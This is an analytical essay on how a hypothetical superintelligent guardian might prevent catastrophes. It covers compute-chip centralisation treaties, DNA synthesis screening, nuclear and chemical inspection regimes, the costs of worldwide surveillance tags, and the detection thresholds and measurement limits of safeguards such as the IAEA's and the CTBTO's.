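A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, however. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without moving any chips, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes such rentals. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to limit them. According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand.

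#### Gathering the chips in one place

The remaining option is to centralise the chips. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that would do this, with the aim of preventing anyone from building a superintelligence. An existing superintelligent guardian could use the same controls to prevent a second superintelligence.

A draft international agreement from November 2025 would allow groups of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000) only in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Within 120 days, each country would have to find all such groups on its territory, move them to declared sites and submit a register of every chip in them, which it would update every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until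 officials certified its destruction. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and plants they could not monitor would have to stop making them.

The limit of 16 comes from the treaty's other main rule, a ban on training any AI system with more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). Sixteen H100s would take about two years to do that much. At the same rate, the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 25 minutes, if someone could connect them all. Smugglers could instead split them into more than 41,000 clusters of 16, which the treaty doesn't monitor. A 3 per cent leak would defeat a ban on a project that needed only a few thousand chips, though it may be tolerable when the aim is to keep a rival country a year or two behind.

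Scher and colleagues insist on finding the chips that companies have already bought, because they think the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Some critics disagree, saying that new chips will soon outnumber the old ones so heavily that the old ones will hardly matter. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s or more, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters of under 100 to be quite difficult to find. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so if smugglers kept taking the same share, the computing power they took would grow just as fast.

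Most people would hardly notice such a treaty, because few individuals own more than 16 H100s. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned, with inspectors on site. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely. The paper argues that this wouldn't be overly onerous, because cloud customers already work that way. The larger drawback is that people would lose the benefits of better AI systems. The treaty would also ban much AI research, since better algorithms would let a small cluster do the work of a large one.

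Chips with secure monitoring built in could eventually remove the need to move chips. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a capable government, and the world would then have to replace or refit the old chips. A superintelligence might shorten the design work considerably, but installing the mechanisms in 22 million chips' worth of existing hardware would still require access to it.

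### DNA synthesis

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it from a sequence the customer sends. These companies are a chokepoint because a dangerous design can do no harm until somebody turns it into physical material. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the usual safeguard. The company compares the order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer seems legitimate, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. In June 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the United States to make this screening compulsory.

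DNA synthesis is a weaker chokepoint than chip manufacturing. It has many everyday uses, and NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* calls it fundamental to innovation in American biotechnology. Providers are more numerous and more widely spread than chipmakers, with about 34 per cent of them in China by ChinaTalk's count. Supplying an AI project takes thousands of smuggled chips, whereas a single wrongly approved DNA order could matter.

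The law covers only part of the trade in synthetic DNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that by late 2026 the United States had a screening policy for federally funded science, but Congress had not extended it to other customers. Bills to require wider screening were before both the Senate and the House. Many large companies screen voluntarily, but some providers don't, and ChinaTalk warns that one poorly regulated supplier can undo the work of all the others. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign companies had to screen in order to sell to American customers. That requirement would not affect providers that don't want American business.

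Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reports that from 13 October 2026 companies following the American DNA screening standard are supposed to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this. Greater intelligence would help directly here, because predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does is a hard scientific problem. A system that solved it could check every order in the world without delaying the harmless ones.

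Present goals are far more modest. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants to achieve by 2030. It wants more than 80 per cent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or machines that make it to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate customers to keep getting DNA cheaply and easily.

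These goals would clearly improve on purely voluntary screening, but they fall far short of what the reference case requires. Suppose that each of its 820 attempts a year depended on one order to a randomly chosen company, that 80 per cent of companies screened, and that 90 per cent of those caught the order. Screening would stop 72 per cent of attempts and let through about 230 a year. The rest of the system could then miss only about one in 2.3 million of the remaining attempts, which is not much easier than the one in 8.2 million allowed without screening.

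The calculation assumes that attackers can't tell which companies are lax. Monrad and colleagues want companies and governments to disclose little enough that a bad actor can't easily work out who might let an order through. Publishing audit results can work against this goal. An inspector who sends test orders and publishes the results by name helps honest customers and regulators, but also gives attackers a list of weak suppliers. If auditors publish only overall results, outsiders have to take the details on trust. Hopkins recommends strengthening independent screening firms and using the benchmarks that NIST, the American standards institute, is developing, which would at least let companies measure themselves against a common test.

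Benchtop synthesisers weaken the chokepoint further because they let a laboratory make its own DNA without any outside company seeing the sequences. A regulator could license the buyers, or require manufacturers to build in screening that checks each sequence before the machine makes it. Like the location checks on AI chips, built-in screening works only as long as the owner can't disable it. Regulators could instead allow only Bostrom's monitored providers to own the machines, but laboratories that had bought one to save time or keep unpublished work confidential would lose much of that benefit.

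### When the ingredients are already everywhere

Bostrom points out that controlling materials and equipment fails if too many parts of the economy need them, or if people everywhere already have them when somebody discovers the danger. In his easy-nukes scenario, a government that confiscated glass and batteries would still miss the broken glass on the ground and the batteries people had hidden.

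A superintelligence could do somewhat better than the government in the story. It might invent a substitute for glass and phase glass out over a few decades, or work out which of several ingredients is cheapest to remove. But replacing a common material takes time, and the danger begins as soon as people learn of the discovery. A sudden restriction on an ordinary material would also reveal its importance to everyone.

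Controls work best when they are in place before anyone knows exactly what they are for. Chip registers would have been easy to set up when the world had a few thousand AI chips, and a rule that DNA synthesizers must screen their own output is easier to apply to machines that nobody has sold yet. A guardian could use its foresight to restrict rare items that seem likely to become dangerous. Some of its guesses would be wrong, and those mistakes would hurt people who needed the items. Foresight would not help with a weapon made from things that every household already owns, since the guardian could only police what people do with them.

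## What would have to be watched, and at what cost

Even with good source control, the guardian would still have to find hidden enrichment plants, small clusters of smuggled chips, and any DNA that gets past screening. If a weapon could be made from household goods alone, the guardian would have to watch every household.

Sensor coverage is the share of the relevant places, people, machines and materials being observed at a given time. The guardian could get it in four ways: by watching facilities, tracking machines and materials, monitoring computers and communications, or watching people. The first three are fairly cheap, but they work only if a project passes through a known building, uses a tracked item or leaves a trace on a computer. Only watching people could catch someone working alone at home with household materials, but it costs far more.

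### Facilities

Facilities stay in one place, and an inspector inside one can notice things no purchase record would show, such as a room missing from the plans. The guardian would first need to know where every facility is.

Nuclear sites have the best records. In 2024 the IAEA carried out over 3,000 checks at more than 1,300 sites. There are more sites than the 700 or so declared facilities mentioned earlier, probably because the total includes "locations outside facilities", which hold only small amounts of nuclear material. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, or about eleven days per site. Even if inspectors always travelled alone, an average site would have none present on 97 per cent of days, so seals and cameras have to cover the rest. In mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements, but the IAEA said it could no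 longer draw conclusions about some states with little nuclear material, because their old-style agreements allow too little checking.

There is no agreed count of high-containment biology laboratories. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 110, 69 and 43 for laboratories at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest level of containment. The lowest is from the World Health Organization. The counts differ partly because their definitions do. The figure of 69, up from 59 two years earlier, comes from King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens* (2023) and includes laboratories that were still planned or under construction. But counts differ even for the United States, which is well documented. In 2008 the Federation of American Scientists listed twelve BSL-4 laboratories there, three under construction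 and two unconfirmed, while the government's own auditors found five.

At the next level down, BSL-3, Garbuglia and colleagues cite a count of 3,515 laboratories in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States. They say no comprehensive international registry exists for either level. *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tried to locate BSL-3 laboratories through their scientific papers, so it misses any that publish nothing. The biosecurity researcher Filippa Lentzos, who helped map the BSL-4 laboratories, told Popular Science that those laboratories are "the very tip of the iceberg", because risky research also goes on in less secure places.

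Any figure for ordinary biology laboratories is therefore a guess. Sotos found 1.56 million people who had published on genetic techniques. If ten of them shared each laboratory, there would be about 156,000 laboratories.

Chemical sites are hard to total from public declarations, because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons' *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists states rather than sites. Ninety states declared relevant activities for 2024. British officials collect information from about 350 organisations each year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. If the other 89 states averaged a fifth as many, the worldwide total would be over 6,000 organisations.

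The number of chips limits how many data centres would have to be watched. The 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 could fill at most 2,200 sites with 10,000 each, or 1.4 million clusters of 16.

| Kind of site | Number |
|---|---|
| Nuclear sites under safeguards | over 1,300 |
| BSL-4 laboratories | 43, 69 or 110 |
| BSL-3 laboratories | about 3,500 |
| Ordinary biology laboratories | perhaps 156,000 |
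| Organisations with declarable chemical activities | perhaps 6,000 |
| Data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents | at most 2,200 |
| Private workshops | unknown; any of roughly 2 billion homes could contain one |

Watching the known high-risk sites would be relatively cheap, at a little over $10 billion a year. There are about 7,000 of them, counting nuclear sites, BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories and large data centres. Keeping two inspectors at each site day and night would take about ten employees per site, or 70,000 people, at $150,000 each per year. Doing the same for 156,000 ordinary laboratories would cost another $230 billion a year, although cameras could replace most of those inspectors.

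Inspectors would also catch accidents, which add 820 events a year in the reference case. Garbuglia and colleagues describe a study of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, of which 69 per cent involved procedural errors by staff. They think the true number of incidents is probably higher, because nobody has to report them.

The obvious weakness is undeclared sites. In July 2025 the head of the OPCW (2025) said he had "no doubt" that Syria's former government had continuously tried to mislead inspectors about the size of its chemical weapons programme. By then his teams had visited four declared locations and five suspected ones. In March 2026 the Security Council heard that Syria might have been required to declare at least two of the places the inspectors had visited, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). Fighting in the region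 had put further visits on hold.

War can also end monitoring of known sites. The IAEA has been unable to inspect the Iranian nuclear facilities damaged in June 2025. A year later it said it "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026). The IAEA (2026) had warned Iran in January that it could not rule out that somebody had diverted the material without declarations from Iran and access to the sites. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable.

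The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a Washington research group, names three places where some of that uranium may be buried: Fordow, a tunnel site at Natanz and nearby Pickaxe Mountain. Satellites can photograph a tunnel's entrances and any trucks outside, but not what is inside. To know that, even a superintelligence would need a sensor in the tunnel or a complete record of everything that had gone in and out.

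Power cuts are easier to prepare for. The head of the IAEA (2026) told its board that a drone strike on 17 May 2026 damaged an electrical installation and forced the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates onto diesel backup. Nuclear plants have generators for such emergencies, but sensors in a small laboratory would need their own batteries.

### Machines and materials

A tracked chip or DNA synthesiser can reveal a project in a building that no inspector knows about. Tracking costs little if the manufacturer builds it in. At an assumed $50 per chip per year, tracking 22 million H100-equivalents would cost about $1.1 billion a year, although retrofitting existing chips could cost much more.

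This method misses anything made before tracking began, anything people build themselves, and anything too ordinary for anyone to track. It also depends on records staying accurate for decades. In 2014, staff on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten boxes of vials dating from 1946 to 1964, some labelled as smallpox virus. The vials were in a government agency's unsecured storage room, even though the US has some of the strictest biosecurity rules in the world.

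International records can also be badly out of date. Of the 90 states that declared chemical activities for 2024, 21 missed the deadline at the end of March 2025, and one of them, Kuwait, filed almost a year late. Machines that report automatically would avoid this delay, but the guardian would then have to work out why a machine had stopped reporting. If 1 per cent of the world's AI chips were offline at any moment for repairs, shipping or lack of power, 220,000 H100-equivalents would be out of contact, enough to fill 22 data centres of 10,000 each. Cargo at sea may be out of range for weeks, so the guardian would need satellite links or seals that record whether a container has been opened.

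### Computers and communications

Most projects involve some reading, shopping and talking, and nearly all of that now passes through computers. Turchin notes that police in New Orleans used software from the data-analysis company Palantir to identify possible future offenders from their social network activity. A superintelligence could do far more with the same data because it could understand technical discussions.

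Text is also very cheap to process. AI companies usually charge for it by the token, which is a fragment of a word. Suppose everybody on Earth wrote, read and said a total of 50,000 words a day, or about 67,000 tokens. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, a language model could read all of it for about $2.50 per person per year, or $20 billion for the whole world. Getting access to the text would be harder than reading it, because much of it is encrypted. The guardian would have to work inside people's phones and computers, as Turchin's police software does, and find a way to cover devices it didn't control.

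Monitoring of this kind is better at detecting intentions and plans than at detecting physical work. It would miss a person who already knew what to do, owned what they needed and told nobody. It would also depend on communications networks, which a damaged undersea cable or a long power cut can disable across a whole region. Facility inspectors with their own generator would be able to keep working during such an outage.

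Turchin mentions "ubiquitous transparency", in which everyone could see everyone else's activity, as a way to monitor the people who run the system. This would help against a corrupt operator, but it would also show a would-be attacker where coverage was weak.

### What watching everybody would cost

Bostrom's wearable freedom tag is the most complete coverage anyone has proposed, because it goes wherever the wearer goes. He gives an example price of $140 per person per year, without a breakdown. For 8.2 billion people, that comes to $1.15 trillion a year, a little under 1 per cent of a world economy of about $120 trillion. He thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself, because countries could spend less on police, courts and prisons.

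Whether $140 is realistic depends mostly on the cost of interpreting the pictures. Suppose a model processes only one frame every ten seconds, and each frame takes 1,000 tokens. Over a year, one tag would produce about 3.15 million frames, or 3.15 billion tokens. At ten cents per million tokens, that costs $315 per person, more than twice Bostrom's figure for the whole system, and about $2.6 trillion for everyone. The price would have to fall below 4.5 cents per million tokens to fit within $140, and that would leave nothing for the tags themselves. At a dollar per million tokens, the total would be $26 trillion, more than a fifth of the world economy.

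Commercial prices change quickly and vary widely between models, so the amount of hardware needed is a better guide. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each of its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. All the tags together would produce 820 billion tokens a second, so a small model with 3 billion parameters would need about 5 × 10^21 operations a second to process them. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. Processing all the tokens would therefore take about 12 million H100s, more than half the world's stock at the end of 2025.

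This would cost much less than it would at the commercial rate. If each H100 costs $31,000 and lasts four years, the chips come to about $96 billion a year. Their electricity, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, adds $12 billion. The total is about $13 per person a year, not counting buildings, networks and staff. But the cost rises in proportion to the size of the model. With 30 billion parameters, it would be about $132 per person, and the 123 million chips required would be more than five times the stock at the end of 2025. With 3 trillion parameters, the system would need 12 billion chips.

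So even a superintelligent guardian could not watch most of the footage itself. Small, much less intelligent models would have to do nearly all the watching and decide what to pass on, and if they mistook a dangerous project for cooking, the superintelligence would never see it. The guardian could design these models far better than people can, and would no doubt get more out of each parameter, but it would still have to ration its own attention.

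The rest of the system also costs money. The prices in the following table are round assumptions rather than quotations.

| Item | Assumption | Dollars per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | $100, replaced every three years | 33 |
| Data transmission | continuous video at one megabit a second, one cent per gigabyte | 39 |
| Storage | two copies kept for 30 days, on disks that cost $30 per terabyte and last five years | 4 |
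| Charging | three watts, 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | 4 |
| Maintenance | one technician per 2,000 tags, paid $20,000 | 10 |
| Total without interpretation | | 90 |

With the 3-billion-parameter model, the total is about $103 per person, or 0.7 per cent of world GDP. With the larger model it is about $222, or 1.5 per cent, and at ten cents per million tokens it is $405, or 2.8 per cent. Bostrom's example therefore looks achievable if small models are good enough. These totals exclude the cost of following up alarms, which could exceed all the other costs if the small models raise too many.

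Some of this processing could be skipped, because people sleep for about a third of the day and ten people in a meeting don't need ten separate interpretations of the same room. If a simple filter in the tag also discarded 90 per cent of frames because nothing had changed, the bill at ten cents per million tokens would drop from $315 to about $32. But checking one frame per second instead of one every ten seconds would cost ten times as much. The frame rate needed depends on how short and how small the telltale actions are.

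Bostrom's variant, in which only people on a list wear tags, would save even more. If 1 per cent of the population wore them, the $405 version would cost $33 billion. In the reference case, however, the list would have to include all 8,200 willing people, because leaving out even one would let through an attempt every ten years.

### What existing camera networks can do

China probably has the closest existing thing to Bostrom's system. Turchin, writing around 2018, describes the country's facial recognition as a more limited version of his AI Police, aimed at ordinary crime. He says the Chinese company SenseTime stored data on hundreds of millions of faces, but he gives no figures on how much crime the system prevented.

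Cameras like these are good at finding somebody the police are already looking for, but have been much less useful for recognising an attack in advance. Before the London bombings of July 2005, cameras filmed the four attackers together at a railway station on their way into the city, but the footage showed only four men with rucksacks. It helped detectives to reconstruct the plot after 52 people had died. Better software might have noticed something unusual about the men, though it would have had to pick them out from thousands of other passengers with bags.

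Public cameras also cover streets, shops and stations, while most people would prepare a weapon indoors. Even a billion cameras would be only one for every eight people, and many would film the same crowds. If the world's 2 billion homes had an average of four rooms, covering them would take 8 billion cameras, about as many as there are people. Fixed cameras would therefore save little compared with tags, although they can run on mains power and people cannot leave them behind.

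### Broken tags and places out of reach

A system that covers 99 per cent of people leaves 82 million unwatched. If someone could carry out a whole attack while their tag was off, and no other safeguard stood in the way, the tolerable miss rate of one in 8.2 million would allow only about 1,000 tags to be off worldwide at any moment.

Ordinary wear alone would leave more people unwatched than that. If tags last three years on average and each takes a day to replace, about 7.5 million people will be unwatched at any time, 7,500 times too many. Giving everybody two tags that fail independently would cut the number with no working tag to about 6,800, and a third tag would cut it to about six. Tripling the tags would add about $67 per person per year for the devices alone, even if only one of the three transmitted at a time.

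This calculation is too strict for a project that takes weeks, because a one-day gap would hide only a small part of it. It is too lenient about failures that affect all three tags together, such as a power cut that outlasts the batteries or the loss of the local network. The tags could keep recording and upload the footage later, but footage that arrives a week late is too late for an interception, though still useful for an investigation. A model running on the tag could still recognise a dangerous act and warn the wearer, but it could not call for help.

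Coverage would also be uneven. Hundreds of millions of people have no electricity at home, so the guardian would have to supply chargers along with the tags, and radio masts where there is no mobile network. Ships and remote settlements would need satellite links, but satellite signals can't penetrate rock or deep water. The guardian could install fixed sensors with cables to the surface in mines and tunnels, but only in those it knew about.

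When a tag stops transmitting in a forest or a cave, the system can detect the loss within seconds and identify the wearer's last known location. But it can't tell whether the battery has died or the wearer has taken the tag off, so it would have to send something to check. At 7.5 million failures a day, that would mean starting about 87 checks every second.

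## How small an activity the sensors must detect

A working sensor in the right place can still miss a project that is too small to register. The guardian's detection threshold, the smallest quantity or activity that its sensors and inspections reliably pick up, has to be lower than the minimum needed for a catastrophe. If 8 kilograms of some material is enough, alarms that go off only at 10 kilograms would miss that amount, no matter how many places have them.

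The threshold has to be lower still if a thief can gather the material gradually. If the thief needs an amount Q and can draw on n sites over k years, and inspectors judge each site's yearly accounts separately, the threshold at each site has to be below Q/(n × k). For 8 kilograms of plutonium, ten years and the roughly 1,300 nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards, that is about 0.6 grams. Few of those sites hold plutonium that could go straight into a bomb, so the true figure would be higher, but even with a hundred sites it would be only 8 grams.

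### How existing treaties set their thresholds

The IAEA's threshold for nuclear material, called the significant quantity, is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines it as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", allowing for material lost during manufacture. The threshold is higher for uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, at 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because this uranium would need further enrichment first.

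People often mistake the significant quantity for the minimum needed for a bomb, according to Moore (2025) in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded, which makes any change politically difficult, so the present figure depends partly on what states will pay for. A guardian would have to use the lower figure, or one lower still, and bear the cost.

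The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but in practice the monitoring equipment limits how small an explosion can be detected. The CTBTO (2025), the organisation that runs the network, plans 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations measure shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Over 90 per cent of the facilities are running, and the CTBTO (2026) puts its whole annual budget at about $130 million. Monitoring the whole planet is cheap for activities that produce signals as strong as those from a nuclear explosion.

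A 2002 study expected the finished network to detect and identify explosions of one kilotonne or more, if nobody tried to hide them. It has turned out to be more sensitive. In *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the National Research Council calculated that in 2007, when the network was still incomplete, its main seismic stations had a 90 per cent chance of detecting an underground explosion of 220 tonnes anywhere in the world where the rock carries shock waves well. Where it doesn't, the explosion had to be 560 tonnes. For Asia, Europe and North Africa the figures were 90 and 220 tonnes. The CTBTO (2026) claims the network can detect about 500 tonnes, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. Explosions in the open air are much easier to detect, and the Council thinks that in most places radioactive particles would reveal one of less than a tonne.

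A recent dispute shows what happens below the threshold. In February 2026 the United States accused China of having carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that an American official put its magnitude at about 2.75. The National Research Council's formula for small explosions at Lop Nor, the Chinese test site, is

magnitude = 4.45 + log₁₀(Y)

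where Y is the explosive yield in kilotonnes. A magnitude of 2.75 would therefore mean about 20 tonnes, if the explosion was in close contact with hard rock. That is a twenty-fifth of what the CTBTO says it can identify.

The CTBTO (2026) confirmed that it had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said it could not tell from its own data what caused them. China denies the accusation. An independent expert told NPR (2026) that the signal was weak and could have been natural, and that only one station had recorded it. The treaty would allow inspectors to visit the site, but only after it enters into force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it, including China and the United States.

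More stations nearby would lower the threshold. The National Research Council puts it at about 20 tonnes with stations within 1,600 kilometres and 5 tonnes with instruments at the test site. But with a lower threshold, the sensors would also detect more earthquakes. About 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4, and the number rises tenfold for each unit below that, so about 370 a day would exceed magnitude 2.75.

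Even a perfect test-ban network would be of limited use to the guardian. A state will usually test a bomb before it builds an arsenal, but a terrorist group's first explosion might be the attack. The guardian therefore needs sensors that can detect somebody collecting materials.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets thresholds of that kind. A site must declare a listed chemical if it handles more than a threshold amount in a year, and international inspectors may visit if the amount exceeds a second, higher threshold. Schedule 2 of the treaty covers chemicals that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those it does. The thresholds below come from UK government (2025) guidance, the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* notes on Schedule 3, and India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also has a page on inspections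 called *Thresholds*.

| Chemicals | Declare above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other chemicals in Schedule 2, part A | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

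The Chemical Weapons Convention sets higher declaration thresholds for chemicals that ordinary factories need more, because otherwise much of the chemical industry would have to file declarations. These thresholds suit a treaty meant mainly to stop states from building arsenals, such as the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material that Syria declared after joining in 2013. They make much less sense against a small group like Aum Shinrikyo, which never had anything close to a national stockpile. To catch such groups, the guardian would have to set the thresholds far lower and process far more declarations.

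The treaty has one safeguard against material spread over many sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also requires each state to declare its national total for every Schedule 2 chemical, with imports and exports by country. If the totals don't add up, some of the chemical has gone missing. But the totals cover a whole country and a whole year, so they can't show where it went, and they arrive months after the year has ended. A guardian that kept one continuous record of every sale could do the same check daily.

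### What measurement error can hide

Some things are easy to account for because inspectors can count them. If a reactor should have 200 fuel assemblies, any other count means there is a problem. But a reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel to extract the plutonium, so the operator has to measure liquids and powders, and the measurements never agree perfectly with the books. The IAEA's glossary calls the difference "material unaccounted for" and treats some of it as normal at such plants. For plutonium reprocessing, it gives an expected uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 1 per cent.

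At a large plant, an uncertainty of 1 per cent is a lot of plutonium. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023) cites an industry estimate that Rokkasho would separate 6.6 tonnes a year at full capacity. One per cent of that is 66 kilograms, or about eight significant quantities. The plant is still unfinished, and its completion date has moved back 27 times, according to *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (Jiji Press, 2026). *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) reports that the operator now plans to reach 3.2 tonnes a year in the 2030 financial year. At that rate, the uncertainty would be 32 kilograms, or four significant quantities.

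More than one standard deviation of material could disappear without anyone being sure. Suppose the full-sized plant closes its books once a year, and inspectors set the alarm threshold so that measurement error alone would trigger it one year in twenty. The threshold would then be a shortfall of about 109 kilograms. But a real loss of 109 kilograms would trigger the alarm only half the time, because the errors are as likely to shrink the apparent shortfall as to enlarge it. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the loss would have to be 217 kilograms, or 27 significant quantities. Losing a single significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent, the rate when nothing is missing, to 6.4 per cent.

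The reference case requires a detection rate much higher than 95 per cent. If these accounts were the only safeguard and could miss just one theft in 8.2 million, the threshold would rise to about 450 kilograms, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution. A detection threshold therefore means little without a stated limit on how often the system may miss an amount of that size.

Better instruments would help, but the plant's accounts would have to be 27 times more accurate to detect one significant quantity 95 per cent of the time. Balancing the accounts more often is easier. With monthly accounts, each balance covers 550 kilograms and has an uncertainty of about 5.5 kilograms, so the sudden loss of 8 kilograms would raise an alarm about 42 per cent of the time. If the same 8 kilograms were lost slowly over a year, each month's loss would still be well within that month's uncertainty.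 Adding up the twelve balances reduces the uncertainty for the year from 66 to 19 kilograms if the errors are random, because they partly cancel out, but errors from an instrument that always reads slightly high would accumulate.

Besides bookkeeping, the IAEA uses cameras, seals and automatic radiation monitors to check whether anyone has moved or opened a container. A camera at a door can show that something left the room even if inspectors don't know to the nearest kilogram how much plutonium is in a tank. This makes it a separate layer of protection, with different weaknesses from bookkeeping.

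A superintelligence with access to everyone's records could combine them to detect losses too small to notice at any single site. Suppose a hundred sites each measure their stock to within 100 grams, and each loses 80 grams. The loss at any one site is smaller than the normal measurement error. But if the errors are independent, the total for all hundred sites is uncertain by only 1 kilogram, so a combined shortfall of 8 kilograms would be almost impossible to explain by chance. No human institution can do this for the whole world, because companies and governments keep much of the necessary data secret.

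### What leaves the building

Accounts cover only declared sites. To find an undeclared site from outside, the guardian would need to detect something that leaves the building, such as heat, radiation, noise, or traces of material in air or water. It could also monitor what goes in, especially electricity.

Any such signal has to stand out from the background. Rocks and cosmic rays produce radiation everywhere. Ocean waves produce a steady low-frequency sound in the air. The National Academies list volcanic blasts, meteors and sonic booms among the sources that analysts could mistake for an explosion.

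The signal also weakens with distance. Radiation from a small source spreads out in all directions, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. If a detector at distance r collects data for a time t, the signal it receives is proportional to t/r², while the random variation in the background is proportional to √t. The ratio between them, which determines how confident anyone can be that the source is there, is therefore proportional to

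√t / r²

The detector needs 16 times as long to reach the same confidence at twice the distance, and 10,000 times as long at ten times the distance, so a one-second measurement becomes one of almost three hours. In practice it takes even longer, because air and walls absorb some of the radiation.

A sensor's range determines how many sensors the world needs. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. If each sensor had a range of 1,000 kilometres, about 50 would be enough, ignoring overlaps. With a range of 10 kilometres, the guardian would need about 470,000, and with a range of 100 metres, about 4.7 billion. Monitoring the test-ban treaty takes only 170 seismic stations because shock waves from an explosion travel thousands of kilometres through rock. Hardly any other activity in a weapons project can be detected from that far away.

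A working reactor is among the easier things to find. One that makes roughly a significant quantity of plutonium a year gives off around 25 megawatts of heat, which has to go into a river or the air, where a satellite with a thermal camera may be able to see it. A large data centre is similar, because almost all the electricity it uses becomes heat. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s use 14 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 homes. Sixteen H100s use only 22 kilowatts, about as much as three electric cars charging at home, which helps explain why Scher and colleagues expect the smallest clusters to be so hard to find.

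The small centrifuge plant that Kemp describes would also be hard to find from a distance, since it would give off no more heat than a supermarket. Enrichment does leave microscopic traces of uranium, and the IAEA's glossary describes laboratory instruments that can analyse samples weighing a few picograms, or trillionths of a gram. But inspectors must first collect the samples, usually by wiping surfaces at the site, so somebody still has to know which building to visit.

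### Two large projects that inspectors missed

Iraq and Syria both hid large nuclear projects. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. The inspectors discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods, one of which used huge electromagnetic separators of a type that the Manhattan Project had used and the United States had later abandoned. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had not visited.

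Iraq's separators needed a great deal of electricity and a large industrial site, so sensor sensitivity wasn't the main problem. Before 1991, the inspectors' job was to check that declared material was where Iraq said it was, and they found little reason for concern in it. Foreign intelligence agencies suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb but badly underestimated how much it had built.

The IAEA responded to discoveries of this kind with a reform programme in 1993. Inspectors would now check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. The programme led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

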